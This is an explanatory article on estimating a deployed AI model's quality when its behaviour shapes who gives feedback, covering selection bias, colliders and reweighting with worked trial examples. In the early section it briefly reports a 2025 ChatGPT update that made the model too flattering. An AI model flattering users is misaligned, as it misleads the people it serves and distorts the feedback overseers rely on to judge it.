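# Estimating the quality of a deployed AI model when its own behaviour shapes who gives feedback, and when reweighting corrects the bias

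## How feedback on a deployed model is gathered and what it is meant to measure

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, in a chat product, a coding tool or a company's support desk. Its developer needs to know how good its answers are and whether a new version is better than the old one. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, comes with correct answers, so the developer can count how many the model gets right. Live use has no such answers to check against, so the developer has to estimate quality from what some users report about some answers. These are rarely a random sample, partly because the model's own behaviour affects which answers get feedback. An answer that breaks someone's program provokes a complaint, a charming one may prevent it, and a frustrating version drives away the people who would have rated it worst. The average rating can then misstate quality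 or put two versions in the wrong order. Statisticians call this selection bias. They can sometimes correct it by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are under-represented in the ratings, but it is hard to know when such weights are valid.

The most familiar way to gather feedback is with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer. Few people press them. In logs from Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs on about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, in roughly 2% of conversations. Surveys cover a whole session but miss anyone who has already closed the window. Some products collect pairwise votes by showing users two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better.

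Developers also judge answers by what users do next, such as copying the answer, asking for another, or giving up. They can also use the user's next message. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled approval and complaint by hand throughout 109 conversations from two collections of chat logs. A few messages had more than one label, such as one that praised an answer and asked the model to continue from step 17. These signals cover far more conversations than feedback buttons do, but somebody has to interpret them.

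Paid reviewers grade some outputs, often ones that an automatic filter has flagged. Developers also learn from user experiments. In some, researchers recruit participants and give them tasks to do with or without the model. In an A/B test, a random group of public users receives the new version. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, a 2025 account of an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures the company uses to judge its A/B tests. So the results of even a properly randomised experiment may depend on voluntary feedback.

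### One interaction, from version to rating

Suppose a user asks a chat product for help with a spreadsheet formula. Before she typed anything, the product had randomly assigned her one of two versions of the model. This assignment is the treatment, A, with A = 1 for the new version and A = 0 for the old. Her region, the age of her account and the subject of her question were already set, and these are the pre-treatment variables, X.

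When the model answers a user, the server logs the answer's length, any refusal, any filter flag, and whether the user abandons the session. Anything in the log that the model's behaviour can change is a post-treatment variable, L. The outcome, Y, is the user's satisfaction with the answer. The user may then rate the answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Selection, S, is 1 if the log contains a rating and 0 otherwise.

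If the new version writes longer answers, and longer answers please people less, then length is a mediator, a post-treatment variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. Separating X from L takes some care. The subject of a user's first message belongs to X, but the subject of her tenth may well belong to L, because she has learned from the first nine answers what the model is good for.

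Y usually has a value even if the user doesn't rate the answer, although an outcome such as next week's satisfaction doesn't exist for a user who leaves today. Her potential outcomes are Y(1), the outcome she would have with the new version, and Y(0), the outcome she would have with the old one. She receives only one version, so nobody can observe the effect on her, Y(1) − Y(0), but an experiment can estimate the average effect over many users. L and S also have potential values. For example, S(1) records whether she would rate an answer from the new version.

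Confounding distorts comparisons between versions when the treatment and the outcome share a cause. In *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected prices and sales ranks for 9,212 toy cars on Amazon. The two were almost unrelated, with a 95% confidence interval for the slope of −0.008 to 0.050 on a logarithmic scale. A famous brand or a television character raises both price and demand, which hides the sales lost to higher prices. The result therefore doesn't show that a seller can raise prices without losing sales. A comparison between model versions is confounded in the same way if only paying subscribers receive the new version and they also ask harder questions. Assigning versions at random removes confounding, because nothing that affects the outcome also affects the assignment.

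### What randomisation leaves open

Randomly assigning interactions to model versions does not control which users give feedback afterwards. In an invented example, 20,000 interactions are split evenly at random between an old version and a new one. The new version is slightly worse, but it apologises gracefully when it fails, so fewer dissatisfied users complain.

| | Old version (A = 0) | New version (A = 1) |
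|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Satisfied users | 8,000 (80%) | 7,600 (76%) |
| Satisfied users who rate | 80 (1%) | 76 (1%) |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 80 (4%) | 48 (2%) |
| Thumbs-up among ratings | 50% | 61% |

The new version's ratings are 11 points higher than the old version's, but its actual quality is 4 points lower. Although the two groups of 10,000 were alike at the start, the version each group received affected who gave ratings, so the two groups of raters differ.

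The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) makes the same point with an imaginary trial of wasabi. Thirty people eat it and thirty do not, and 17 die in each group, so wasabi has no effect. But wasabi eaters and heart patients drop out more often. Among the people who remain, the investigator sees 4 deaths in 9 wasabi eaters and 11 in 22 others, a risk ratio of 0.89 that makes wasabi look protective.

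Selection that happens before random assignment doesn't bias the comparison between versions. A trial that enrols only volunteers still compares similar groups, because the volunteers are divided at random after they agree to take part. Something similar holds when users decide whether to rate after assignment, provided the decision depends only on facts fixed beforehand. Suppose programmers rate three times as often as other people under both versions, and nothing else affects who rates. Programmers make up half the users, and the new version raises satisfaction by 10 points among them and by 2 among the rest. The average gain is 6 points over all users but 8 among raters, three quarters of whom are programmers. The 8-point gain is a sound estimate for a population with that share of programmers, and weighting the ratings by occupation recovers the 6-point gain for all users. When the version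 itself changes who rates, as in the table, knowing users' occupations doesn't help.

### Colliders, weights and the missing reason for silence

The wasabi result is an instance of a general structure. A collider is a variable with two causes, and restricting the data to one of its values creates a false association between those causes. Zhang and Lu (2025), in *On the Graphical Rules for Recovering the Average Treatment Effect*, simulate a randomised trial of a malaria drug that does nothing: 40% of participants have malaria in either arm. Both malaria and the drug cause fever. Of the feverish, 90% take the blood test that reveals malaria, against 10% of the others. With 1,000 people in each arm, those chances give:

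- Without the drug, 340 people take the test and 232 of them have malaria (68%).
- With the drug, 580 people take the test and 328 of them have malaria (57%).

A drug that has no effect on malaria appears to prevent it among people who take a malaria test. Most of them have a fever, which is a collider because both malaria and the drug can cause it. When the drug explains a patient's fever, malaria isn't needed to explain it, so malaria is rarer among the tested patients who took the drug. The problem got worse as Zhang and Lu enlarged the sample, with the share of naive confidence intervals that contained the true effect of zero falling to nothing. A content flag can be a collider in the same way when both a new version's style and a bad answer trigger it.

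Selection is ignorable when it is unrelated to the outcome among cases that are alike on the logged variables. Here users rate good and bad answers equally often within each topic:

- Coding: 700 of 1,000 answers are good, and users rate 10% of each kind, so 70 of 100 ratings are good.
- Travel: 900 of 1,000 answers are good, and users rate 2% of each kind, so 18 of 20 ratings are good.

Pooling the ratings gives 88 out of 120, or 73%, when the truth is 80%. Within each topic the ratings are right, and only the mix of topics is off. An inverse-probability weight mends the mix. It is one divided by the chance that a case enters the record, so each coding rating counts as 10 answers and each travel rating as 50:

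(70 × 10 + 18 × 50) / (100 × 10 + 20 × 50) = 1,600 / 2,000 = 80%

In the wasabi trial, 4 of the 20 heart patients who ate wasabi stayed to the end. Each of the four gets a weight of 5, so she represents herself and four patients who left. Weighting every other group by the same method returns the risk ratio to 1.

Reweighting corrects the bias only under certain conditions. Every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of entering the record, a requirement known as positivity. If nobody rates travel answers, for example, there are no travel ratings to reweight. The logged variables must also account for whatever connects selection with the outcome, and Hernán and Robins point out that this cannot be tested from the data. Weights built from L require further conditions on how the version, L and the outcome affect one another.

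Often the assumption fails in an obvious direction. Selection is outcome-dependent when it still varies with the outcome after the analyst has held every logged variable fixed. Take the same 2,000 answers, with users who complain more readily than they praise:

- Coding: users rate 5% of the good answers and 20% of the bad, so 35 of 95 ratings are good.
- Travel: users rate 1% of the good answers and 6% of the bad, so 9 of 15 ratings are good.

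Weighting by topic restores the two topics to equal shares and gives an estimate of 48%, but the true value is still 80%. No one could detect the error from the ratings alone, because a much worse model with ignorable selection could have produced the same 110 ratings.

Chat feedback seems to lean negative. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), users rate when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. The paper cites a production system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw ratings and 83% after correction. The 83% figure depends on the correction, so the gap is better evidence that the bias can be very large than of its exact size.

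### Which number is wanted

Before choosing weights, an analyst has to define the target quantity, which is the exact average, difference or preference the weights should recover, together with the population it describes. In the table below, E[ ] means an average and the vertical bar means "among cases with".

| Target quantity | In symbols | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality over all outputs | E[Y(a)] | How good are the answers of version a? |
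| Difference over all users | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] | What would moving everybody to the new version change? |
| Effect among the cases actually recorded | E[Y(1) − Y(0) ∣ S = 1] | What does the version change for the cases now in the log? |
| Net difference among recorded cases | E[Y(1) ∣ S(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) ∣ S(0) = 1] | How would the average rating move if everybody switched? |
| Preference between two given answers | P(Y = 1 ∣ prompt, first answer, second answer) | How often would voters prefer the first answer? |

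Even the simplest of these needs a stated population. If one user sends 100 messages and is happy with 90% of the replies, while ten others send one message each and half of them are happy, quality is 86% averaged over outputs and 54% averaged over users. A developer who pays for computing by the message might reasonably want a different figure from one who is worried about losing customers. A preference between two answers covers only one prompt and one pair of texts, so using preferences to rank two models requires first deciding which prompts count and how often.

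The two quantities for recorded cases look similar. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, distinguish them using the example of a company that introduces flexible hours to reduce sick days. The scheme changes both how often people fall ill and who stays with the company, perhaps keeping employees with chronic conditions who would otherwise have left. The effect among current employees compares sick days for the same group of people with and without the scheme. The net difference compares sick days in the workforce the company would have with the scheme and in the workforce it would have without it. Management may care most about the net difference, but it is not in general a causal effect, because the two workforces can include different people.

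A dashboard that subtracts one version's average rating from the other's computes E[Y ∣ A = 1, S = 1] − E[Y ∣ A = 0, S = 1]. If users were assigned to versions at random, this equals the net difference. This is why the new version in the earlier table gains 11 points. Its average rating would rise by that much even though its users would be less satisfied.

Pearl (2015), in *Conditioning on Post-treatment Variables*, makes the same distinction using an example in which schooling raises skill and skill alone determines salary. If everyone were given a set amount of schooling, that amount would make no difference to the salaries of those who then reached a given skill level. But among people who have that skill today, some had no schooling, and schooling would have raised their skill and therefore their pay. Peng Ding warns in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) that a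 comparison within one level of a post-treatment variable generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged.

### The effect among those stopped

A 2020 dispute over police records showed how easily an effect "among the selected" is mistaken for something else. American police databases include the people officers stopped but not those they saw and let pass. Let A be the civilian's race (1 for a minority), S the stop, and Y the use of force. The political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo argued that comparing the use of force among stopped people can be badly misleading if officers discriminate in whom they stop. Researchers at Stanford and New York University criticized their mathematics, mainly over which assumptions the argument required.

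Qingyuan Zhao, a statistician at Cambridge, thought the criticism was valid but misplaced. In a blog post, *Is this estimand really an average treatment effect?* (2020), Zhao examined a quantity that neither side had challenged, the average "effect among those stopped by police", or E[Y(1) − Y(0) ∣ S = 1]. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) then proved in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* that this quantity can have the opposite sign to the discrimination it appears to measure.

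The supplement to *A note on post-treatment selection* gives an example that is easiest to follow with 10,000 encounters, 1% of them involving minority civilians. Officers would stop 16% of civilians if all were from the minority and 15% if all were white. They use force only after a stop, on 11% of the minority civilians they stop and 10% of the white ones. The police are therefore biased against the minority both in making stops and in using force.

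| Officers would stop the civilian | All encounters | Actual stops | Effect of minority race on the chance of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the race | 1,000 | 1,000 | +1 point |
| Only if from the minority | 600 | 6 | +11 points |
| Only if white | 500 | 495 | −10 points |
| Never | 7,900 | 0 | 0 |

Over all encounters the average effect is +0.26 points, which correctly shows bias against the minority. Among the 1,501 actual stops it is about −2.6 points. Nearly all the civilians in the example are white, so the stopped group contains almost everyone officers would stop only if white and hardly anyone they would stop only if from the minority. For the stops, the supplement prints −0.0039, which has the same sign but is the sum before division by the share of encounters that end in a stop.

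A defender of the quantity can remove the paradox by assuming that officers never stop people merely for being white. As Zhao and colleagues observe, this assumption also guarantees that race cannot lower a minority civilian's chance of facing force by making a stop less likely, so a study that adopts it has assumed part of its answer.

Their own analysis estimates the ratio of risks over all encounters. They multiply the ratio among stops by the odds that a stop involves a minority civilian, divided by the odds that an encounter does. In New York's stop-and-frisk records, the ratio among stops for Black against white civilians was 1.29. After correction it was between 13.6 and 32.3, depending on which outside survey was used for the racial make-up of encounters. Those surveys cover residents or people with police contact, and no source counts everyone an officer sees, so the range deserves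 more attention than any single value in it. The method also requires every unrecorded outcome to be zero, which is reasonable for force when there was no stop, but we don't know what rating an unrated answer would have received.

With ratings, the average effect among recorded cases still depends on the mix of treatments, which here is the share of traffic each version gets. Suppose there are two equally large groups of users. The first rates only when given the new version, which lowers its satisfaction by 20 points. The second rates only when given the old version, and the new one would raise its satisfaction by 10 points. If the new version gets 1% of traffic, its average effect among recorded cases is a gain of 9.7 points. If it gets 90%, the average effect is a loss of 17 points, even though the versions and the users are the same.

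A group whose membership the treatment cannot change would avoid this. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) works with such groups, for instance drivers whom police would stop regardless of perceived race. Here, the equivalent group is users who would rate under either version. The effect among these users is causal, but they cannot be identified from the log, because a rating under the new version does not show whether the same user would have rated under the old one.

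## Reweighting by a logged consequence of the model's behaviour

An analyst cannot identify from a log the users who would rate under either version, but can sometimes estimate the average effect over all users. The log must record whatever led people to give feedback, even if that was itself a consequence of the model's behaviour. Suppose users of a coding assistant mostly fill in its survey after the code has crashed. A crash is a post-treatment variable, L, which analysts are usually advised to leave out. Zhang and Lu (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, an analyst can use L to correct the selection and still obtain the treatment's whole effect. The proof is in *Generalized Simple Graphical Rules for Assessing Selection Bias*, an earlier version of their paper with the malaria trial. They wrote for epidemiologists, but the mathematics is not specific to medicine. Weighting each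 recorded case by the inverse of its chance of selection given L can be called mediator reweighting, although L need not be a mediator.

### A vaccine trial worked by hand

One of the trials that Zhang and Lu simulate gives a vaccine to a random half of the participants. The outcome Y is a headache, L is infection, and S is whether the person reports having had a headache or not. Three rules generate the data:

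- P(L = 1) = 0.7 − 0.5A. The vaccine cuts infections from 70% to 20%.
- P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.1A + 0.5L. Infection adds 50 points to the chance of a headache, and the vaccine adds 10 points of its own.
- P(S = 1) = 0.1 + 0.8L. Infected people often end up in hospital, where staff record their symptoms, so 90% of them report. Only 10% of the others do.

With 1,000 people in each arm, the expected counts are as follows.

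| | People | Headaches | People who report | Headaches among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine, infected | 700 | 420 | 630 | 378 |
| No vaccine, not infected | 300 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Vaccine, infected | 200 | 140 | 180 | 126 |
| Vaccine, not infected | 800 | 160 | 80 | 16 |

The vaccine reduces headaches from 450 to 300 per 1,000 people, an effect of −0.15. Among people who report, the rates are 57.7% (381/660) without the vaccine and 54.6% (142/260) with it, a difference of −0.03. This difference is smaller because the vaccine prevents headaches by preventing infections, and the people it keeps well seldom report. In the simulations with 1,000 participants or fewer, analysing only the reports failed to detect the effect more than 90% of the time.

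There are two ways to repair the estimate. The g-formula takes the headache rate in each infection group from the reports, then averages those rates using the share of the whole arm that was infected:

No vaccine: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45

Vaccine: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.30

Weighting instead counts each infected person who reports as 1/0.9 people and each uninfected one as 1/0.1:

No vaccine: (378/0.9 + 3/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.45

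Vaccine: (126/0.9 + 16/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.30

Both give −0.15. Weighted estimates from 1,000 simulated participants detected the effect more often than the uncorrected comparison did with 10,000.

The same table could describe the coding assistant. Let A be the new version, L a crash, Y a dissatisfied user and S a completed survey. The new version crashes far less but is slightly more annoying otherwise. It lowers dissatisfaction by 15 points, but the survey shows a drop of 3.

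### The formulas and their conditions

Real logs also contain pre-treatment variables X, such as the topic of the request. The g-formula for the average outcome under version a is then

E[Y(a)] = Σₓ Σₗ E[Y ∣ A = a, L = l, S = 1, X = x] · P(L = l ∣ A = a, X = x) · P(X = x)

Only the first factor comes from recorded cases. The other two describe everyone, whether or not their outcome is in the log. The weighting formula is

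E[Y(a)] = E[ 1(A = a) · S · Y / ( P(S = 1 ∣ L, X, A) · P(A = a ∣ X) ) ]

where 1(A = a) equals 1 for cases that received version a and 0 for the rest. Dividing by P(A = a ∣ X) makes up for any uneven assignment. The effect of the new version is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] under either formula.

Zhang and Lu prove each formula from three conditions. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the variables after the bar are held fixed.

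| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and outcome | Y(a) ⊥ S(a) ∣ L(a), X | Among cases alike on L and X, good and bad outcomes are equally likely to enter the record. |
| Treatment and outcome, for the g-formula | Y(a) ⊥ A ∣ L(a), S(a), X | Among cases alike on L, X and selection, the version received is unrelated to how the case would turn out under version a. |
| Treatment, outcome and selection, for weighting | (Y(a), S(a)) ⊥ A ∣ L(a), X | Among cases alike on L and X, the version received is unrelated both to how the case would turn out and to whether it would enter the record. |
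| Treatment and L | L(a) ⊥ A ∣ X | Among cases alike on X, the version received is unrelated to the value L would take under version a. |

In an A/B test, random assignment guarantees every condition that involves A, so the analyst only has to justify the condition linking selection and outcome.

The log must also contain L for cases without a recorded outcome. The g-formula requires only how common each value of L was in each arm, within levels of X, but fitting weights usually requires L for each case. Server logs often meet this requirement, since servers record crashes whether or not anyone fills in a survey. Positivity must also hold for every combination of L, X and A that occurs in the target population.

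To compute the weights, Zhang and Lu fit a logistic regression that predicts S from L over all cases, recorded or not. They then divide the weighted sum of outcomes either by the number of cases, allowing for each arm's share, or by the sum of the weights. A standard weighted regression gives the same estimate as the second method, but the standard error it reports doesn't account for the uncertainty in the weights.

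L may also include many variables, such as crashes, retries and session length, which makes its full distribution hard to model. De Aguas, Pensar and colleagues (2024), in *Recovering target causal effects from post-exposure selection induced by missing outcome data*, avoid that step with two regressions. The first predicts the outcome from A, L and X, using cases where the outcome was recorded. The second regresses those predictions, made for all cases, on A and X alone. They also combine regression with weighting in an estimator that tolerates some modelling errors. In an A/B test, where the assignment probabilities are known, only the outcome regression or the selection model needs to be correct. The estimate can still be biased if people withhold feedback for reasons that weren't recorded.

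### When the outcome itself causes L

In the vaccine trial, L is a mediator, because infection comes between the vaccine and the headache. The formulas also work when L is a common effect of the treatment and the outcome. In the malaria trial, for example, the useless drug and malaria both cause fever, and fever determines who takes the blood test.

Without the drug, 58% of people with malaria take the test and only 18% of the others do, so selection clearly depends on the outcome. But all of the dependence runs through fever, because the chance of testing, 90% with a fever and 10% without, is the same for people with malaria and people without it. Of the 232 infected people who test positive without the drug, 216 have a fever and 16 do not. With the drug, the corresponding numbers are 324 and 4. Weighting gives:

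No drug: (216/0.9 + 16/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.40

Drug: (324/0.9 + 4/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.40

The drug's false benefit of 12 points disappears. For a deployed model, L might be a click on the button that asks for another answer. Bad answers cause these clicks, and the new version's style may too. Suppose the product shows its survey after most of these clicks but after few other answers, and people respond equally often whatever they thought of the answer. The survey can then over-represent bad answers, but reweighting can still give a correct estimate. Similar reasoning applies to reviewers who see only flagged outputs and to people who vote between two answers, though it is harder to apply to the votes.

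The correction fails once the outcome affects selection in some other way. Suppose feverish people without malaria feel less ill, so only 60% of them take the test. Malaria is then over-represented among feverish people who test. Even with selection chances estimated separately in each arm, both formulas give malaria rates of 42% without the drug and 46% with it, so a drug that does nothing appears to cause the disease. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) proves more generally that if the outcome directly affects selection and the analyst has only the selected cases, no method can recover the outcome's distribution under each treatment without further assumptions, however large the sample. The proof constructs two populations that have different true distributions but produce identical records.

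### Why earlier rules reject both cases

Researchers often check conditions like these on a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Two variables can be associated if a path of arrows connects them. Holding fixed a common cause, or a variable in the middle of a chain, blocks the path, but holding fixed a collider (a common effect of two variables on the path) opens it. Several earlier sets of rules turn these checks into short tests of whether an analysis is safe. The vaccine and malaria trials fail all three tests that Zhang and Lu examine.

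Those tests are tied to a particular kind of calculation. The analyst compares the two arms within each level of some variable, then averages the differences using one set of shares for both arms:

Σₗ ( E[Y ∣ A = 1, L = l, S = 1] − E[Y ∣ A = 0, L = l, S = 1] ) · P(L = l)

This is sensible for a user's region, because a new version doesn't change where anyone lives. It goes wrong for infection, because the vaccine changes who gets infected. Across both arms of the vaccine trial, 45% of people are infected, so the calculation assigns that rate to the vaccinated group, whose actual rate was 20%, and misses the vaccine's benefit. The g-formula instead uses each arm's own infection rate.

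| Estimated effect, in percentage points | Vaccine trial | Malaria trial |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | −15 | 0 |
| Recorded cases, uncorrected | −3 | −12 |
| Same shares of L for both arms | +10 | −16 |
| Each arm's own shares of L (g-formula) | −15 | 0 |
| Inverse-probability weights | −15 | 0 |

Bareinboim and colleagues' selection-backdoor criterion allows the use of a post-treatment variable only if the treatment and the pre-treatment variables block every path between it and the outcome. Both trials fail this test, because infection causes headaches in one and malaria causes fever in the other. Leaving L out doesn't help, because selection and outcome then remain connected. In 2018 Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, in *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*, extended the approach to cases where some variables are known for the whole population and others only for the selected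 sample. Their generalised adjustment criterion excludes any variable on a causal path from treatment to outcome, and anything such a variable affects. It therefore excludes infection, which is on the path in the vaccine trial, and fever, which is an effect of malaria, the outcome in the other trial. They prove that the criterion holds if and only if their adjustment formula is valid, so failing it rules out that formula but not others.

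Mathur and Shpitser ask when an analysis of the recorded cases alone is unbiased. For the average effect over everyone, they require Y(a) ⊥ A ∣ S(a), Z and Y(a) ⊥ S(a) ∣ Z, where Z contains only variables that the treatment cannot affect. They exclude other variables, arguing that controlling for them "is not necessary to eliminate confounding or selection bias" and can create new bias. They are right about the new bias, as the +10 and −16 in the table show. But their claim that such variables are unnecessary is too strong for these two trials, where no pre-treatment variable makes selection independent of the outcome. Zhang and Lu reach a different conclusion partly because they assume that L is also known for unrecorded cases, so the analyst can use it to correct the bias.

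The g-formula predates the 2025 paper. Bareinboim and colleagues already had a version for conditional probabilities, and Zhang and Lu credit Breskin, Cole and Hudgens with applying it to a randomised trial in a 2018 example. In that example, a vaccine causes pain at the injection site, people in poor health feel more pain, and those in pain tend to leave the trial. In *Constructing g-computation estimators*, Zivich and Lu (2025) simulated a version of this example 5,000 times, with 1,000 participants each time. The true effect was −0.219, and about a fifth of outcomes were missing.

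| Method | Average error | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases, uncorrected | −0.028 | 87% |
| Standard g-computation, including pain | −0.144 | 2% |
| Modified g-computation | −0.001 | 95% |
| Inverse-probability weights | −0.001 | 95% |

Standard g-computation predicts everyone's outcome under each treatment and averages over the whole trial. The modified form averages the predictions for a treatment only over the people who received it. The two can differ by a single line of code, and using the wrong one produced about five times as much error as making no correction.

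Adding L to an ordinary regression of the outcome on the treatment causes a related problem. As Chernozhukov and colleagues explain, controlling for a mediator leaves only the part of the effect that doesn't pass through it. In the vaccine trial, that regression gives +0.10, so the analyst would conclude that the vaccine causes headaches.

### Which hidden causes matter

All these simulations satisfy the assumptions by construction, so they confirm that the algebra and the estimators work but can't show that any real log meets the conditions. Zhang and Lu acknowledge that assuming the logged variables fully separate selection from outcome may be a strong assumption, and they leave the effects of violating it to future research. An analyst has to consider the possible hidden causes one at a time.

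**A hidden cause of both L and Y** does not bias the corrected estimate if it affects who responds only through L. In the injection example, poor health affects both pain and disease and is not measured, but the correction still works because health affects dropout only through pain. Similarly, a messy codebase could make a coding assistant's answers crash more often and leave its users less happy. The analyst doesn't need to measure the mess if it affects whether users fill in the survey only through the crashes.

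**A hidden cause of both S and Y** makes the method fail. Suppose half the users are experts, who judge answers more harshly and rate them more often, and the log doesn't record who is an expert. To keep the arithmetic short, consider only sessions without a crash, and suppose the version doesn't affect their number.

| | Novices | Experts | True average | Average among ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
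| Chance of rating | 5% | 15% | | |
| Satisfied with the old version | 90% | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Satisfied with the new version | 96% | 70% | 83% | 76.5% |

Weighting by crashes changes nothing here, since none of these sessions crashed. The gain appears to be 1.5 points when it is really 3. If the new version had helped experts and novices equally, the estimated quality level would still have been wrong, but the estimated difference between versions would have been right. Logging expertise and including it in X corrects both estimates.

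**A hidden cause of both L and S** is harder to judge. It does no harm if L is a mediator and nothing hidden connects L to the outcome. If L also shares a hidden cause with the outcome, L is a collider between the two hidden causes, and holding it fixed links selection to the outcome. De Aguas and colleagues show that their criteria fail in this case, though they cite earlier work suggesting that the associations would have to be unrealistically strong to cause much bias. That reassurance doesn't apply when the outcome causes L. A single hidden cause of L and S is then enough, because L is already a collider between that cause and the outcome. Clicks for another answer are probably an example, because an engaged user clicks more of everything, including the rating buttons. An analyst who builds weights from such clicks should have a measure of engagement from before the test to include in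 X.

**Selection that changes the outcome** also violates the conditions. Mathur and Shpitser describe a study of payments for quitting smoking in which people who stayed in the study could keep getting advice on how to quit. The recorded outcomes then differ from what they would have been without the follow-up. The same would happen if reviewers fixed the answers they reviewed before users judged them. For some such cases, Mathur and Shpitser suggest estimating the effect of the treatment if everybody were recorded.

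**A common cause of A and S** matters only when assignment isn't random. Suppose business customers are more likely to get the new version and their account managers urge them to answer surveys, but the type of account affects neither crashes nor satisfaction. Zhang and Lu's theorem for weighting requires X to include the type of account, but their theorem for the g-formula does not. The requirement for weighting is sufficient but not necessary, because when the selection model includes A, as P(S = 1 ∣ L, X, A) does, the selection probabilities cancel and the weighting formula reduces to the g-formula. Simplifying the model to P(S = 1 ∣ L, X) can bias the estimate, though it is correct in the randomised examples where Zhang and Lu do it. In the business example, an analyst who leaves out A would mistake the effect of the account managers' urging on survey response for an effect of crashes.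 A should also stay in the model if the version affects selection directly, for instance by showing the survey more prominently.

The other conditions can also be stricter than necessary. Zivich and Lu simulate an observational study of antidepressants and lung cancer in which a cardiovascular risk score determines who stays in the study. Depression and workplace exposures are both unmeasured. Depression affects antidepressant use and the score, so the condition linking treatment and L fails. Workplace exposures affect the score and the risk of cancer. A standard analysis that held the score and smoking fixed had an average error of 0.029. Averaging over the score separately for each treatment and smoking status, and then over smoking, reduced the error to 0.004, and weighting reduced it to zero. The bias can still be corrected because smoking alone accounts for the confounding and the score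 alone accounts for selection.

The sequential adjustment criteria of de Aguas and colleagues cover this kind of problem. Adjusting for pre-treatment variables must remove the confounding between treatment and outcome, and adding post-treatment variables must then make the outcome independent of selection. The g-formula then gives the estimate. They applied the criteria to 9,352 Norwegian schoolchildren diagnosed with ADHD. Stimulant medication can cause insomnia and weight loss, which may influence who sits the national tests. They found a small positive effect of medication on scores and a small upward selection bias. The medication was not randomised, so the result depends on having measured both the confounders and the reasons for missing a test.

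### Weights that split an effect into parts

Mediation analysis also uses weights built from a mediator, but for a different purpose, and the similar names make the two methods easy to confuse. It divides a treatment's effect into the part that passes through the mediator and the part that doesn't. *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies* (2021) describes weights that make the mediator as common in the treated group as it is in the control group. The weighted average estimates E[Y(1, L(0))], the average outcome if everyone were treated but each person's mediator took the value it would have without treatment.

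In the vaccine trial, each vaccinated person's mediation weight is the probability of that person's infection status without the vaccine, divided by its probability with the vaccine.

| Vaccinated person | Mediation weight | Selection weight |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 | 1/0.9 = 1.1 |
| Not infected | 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 | 1/0.1 = 10 |

Mediation weights and selection weights adjust in opposite directions. Applying mediation weights to all 1,000 vaccinated people gives a headache rate of 55%. The direct effect is 55 − 45 = +10 points and the indirect effect is 30 − 55 = −25 points, for a total of −15 points. Selection weights give the total effect from the reports but don't separate it into direct and indirect effects.

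An analyst who wants the division but has only the reports needs to multiply both kinds of weight together. The estimate is then (126 × 3.5/0.9 + 16 × 0.375/0.1) / 1,000, which is again 55%. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) studies disparities in listing patients for liver transplants, and likewise combines standard mediation estimators with a separate model of selection.

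Using one kind of weight where another is needed can give a worse estimate than using none. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026) simulated treatments that were not randomly assigned. Mediator weights alone removed 80% to 100% of the bias in the indirect effect, but left an error of 0.11 to 0.55 in the direct effect. In every design, this error was larger than that of the uncorrected estimate. Adding weights for treatment assignment cut it to 0.009 or less.

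Mediation analysis also needs stronger assumptions. A hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome invalidates the division of the total effect into two parts, but not the estimate of the total effect itself. De Aguas and colleagues give this as a reason not to calculate the total by estimating the two parts and adding them. A team can ignore how messy the codebases are when estimating whether the new coding assistant is better, but has to measure the messiness to find out how much of the improvement comes from fewer crashes.

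### Questions to ask before using the weights

1. **Which average is wanted?** The weights estimate the effect over all cases. For the change in the average rating on a dashboard, a randomised test needs no weights.
2. **Did the product assign versions at random?** If not, X must contain enough to account for who received which version.
3. **What makes a case enter the record?** It helps to list every cause, including the placement of the survey and the habits of its users, before looking at which ones the log contains.
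4. **Does the log contain those causes for unrecorded cases too?** A reason that people give only in the survey itself cannot supply the weights.
5. **Among cases alike on L and X, would a bad outcome still be more or less likely to enter the record than a good one?** If so, these weights are not valid. The team then needs an audit sample, which is a random sample, with known sampling chances, of cases that would otherwise go unreviewed.
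6. **If the outcome causes L, does anything unlogged affect both L and selection?** General engagement is the usual suspect for clicks, retries and copied answers.
7. **Does being recorded change the outcome?** If it does, the team should redefine the target or measure the outcome before anyone intervenes.
8. **Are there recorded cases for every combination of version, L and X that matters?** Combinations with very few produce huge weights, which call for diagnostic checks.
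9. **Does the calculation keep the versions apart?** The selection model should include A unless there is good reason to leave it out, and the g-formula must use each version's own distribution of L.

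## When human reviewers see only flagged outputs

Human review is too slow and costly to cover everything a deployed model writes, so reviewers read only a selection. Often a classifier, a separate model, scores each output for likely faults and flags those above a threshold. A simple rule may also flag every refusal, or every answer that mentions a drug dose, and users can report answers. In each case the flag is a post-treatment variable, because a model version that writes differently will be flagged at a different rate.

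Suppose two versions of a model each produce 10,000 outputs, and the same classifier screens both.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs | 2,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) |
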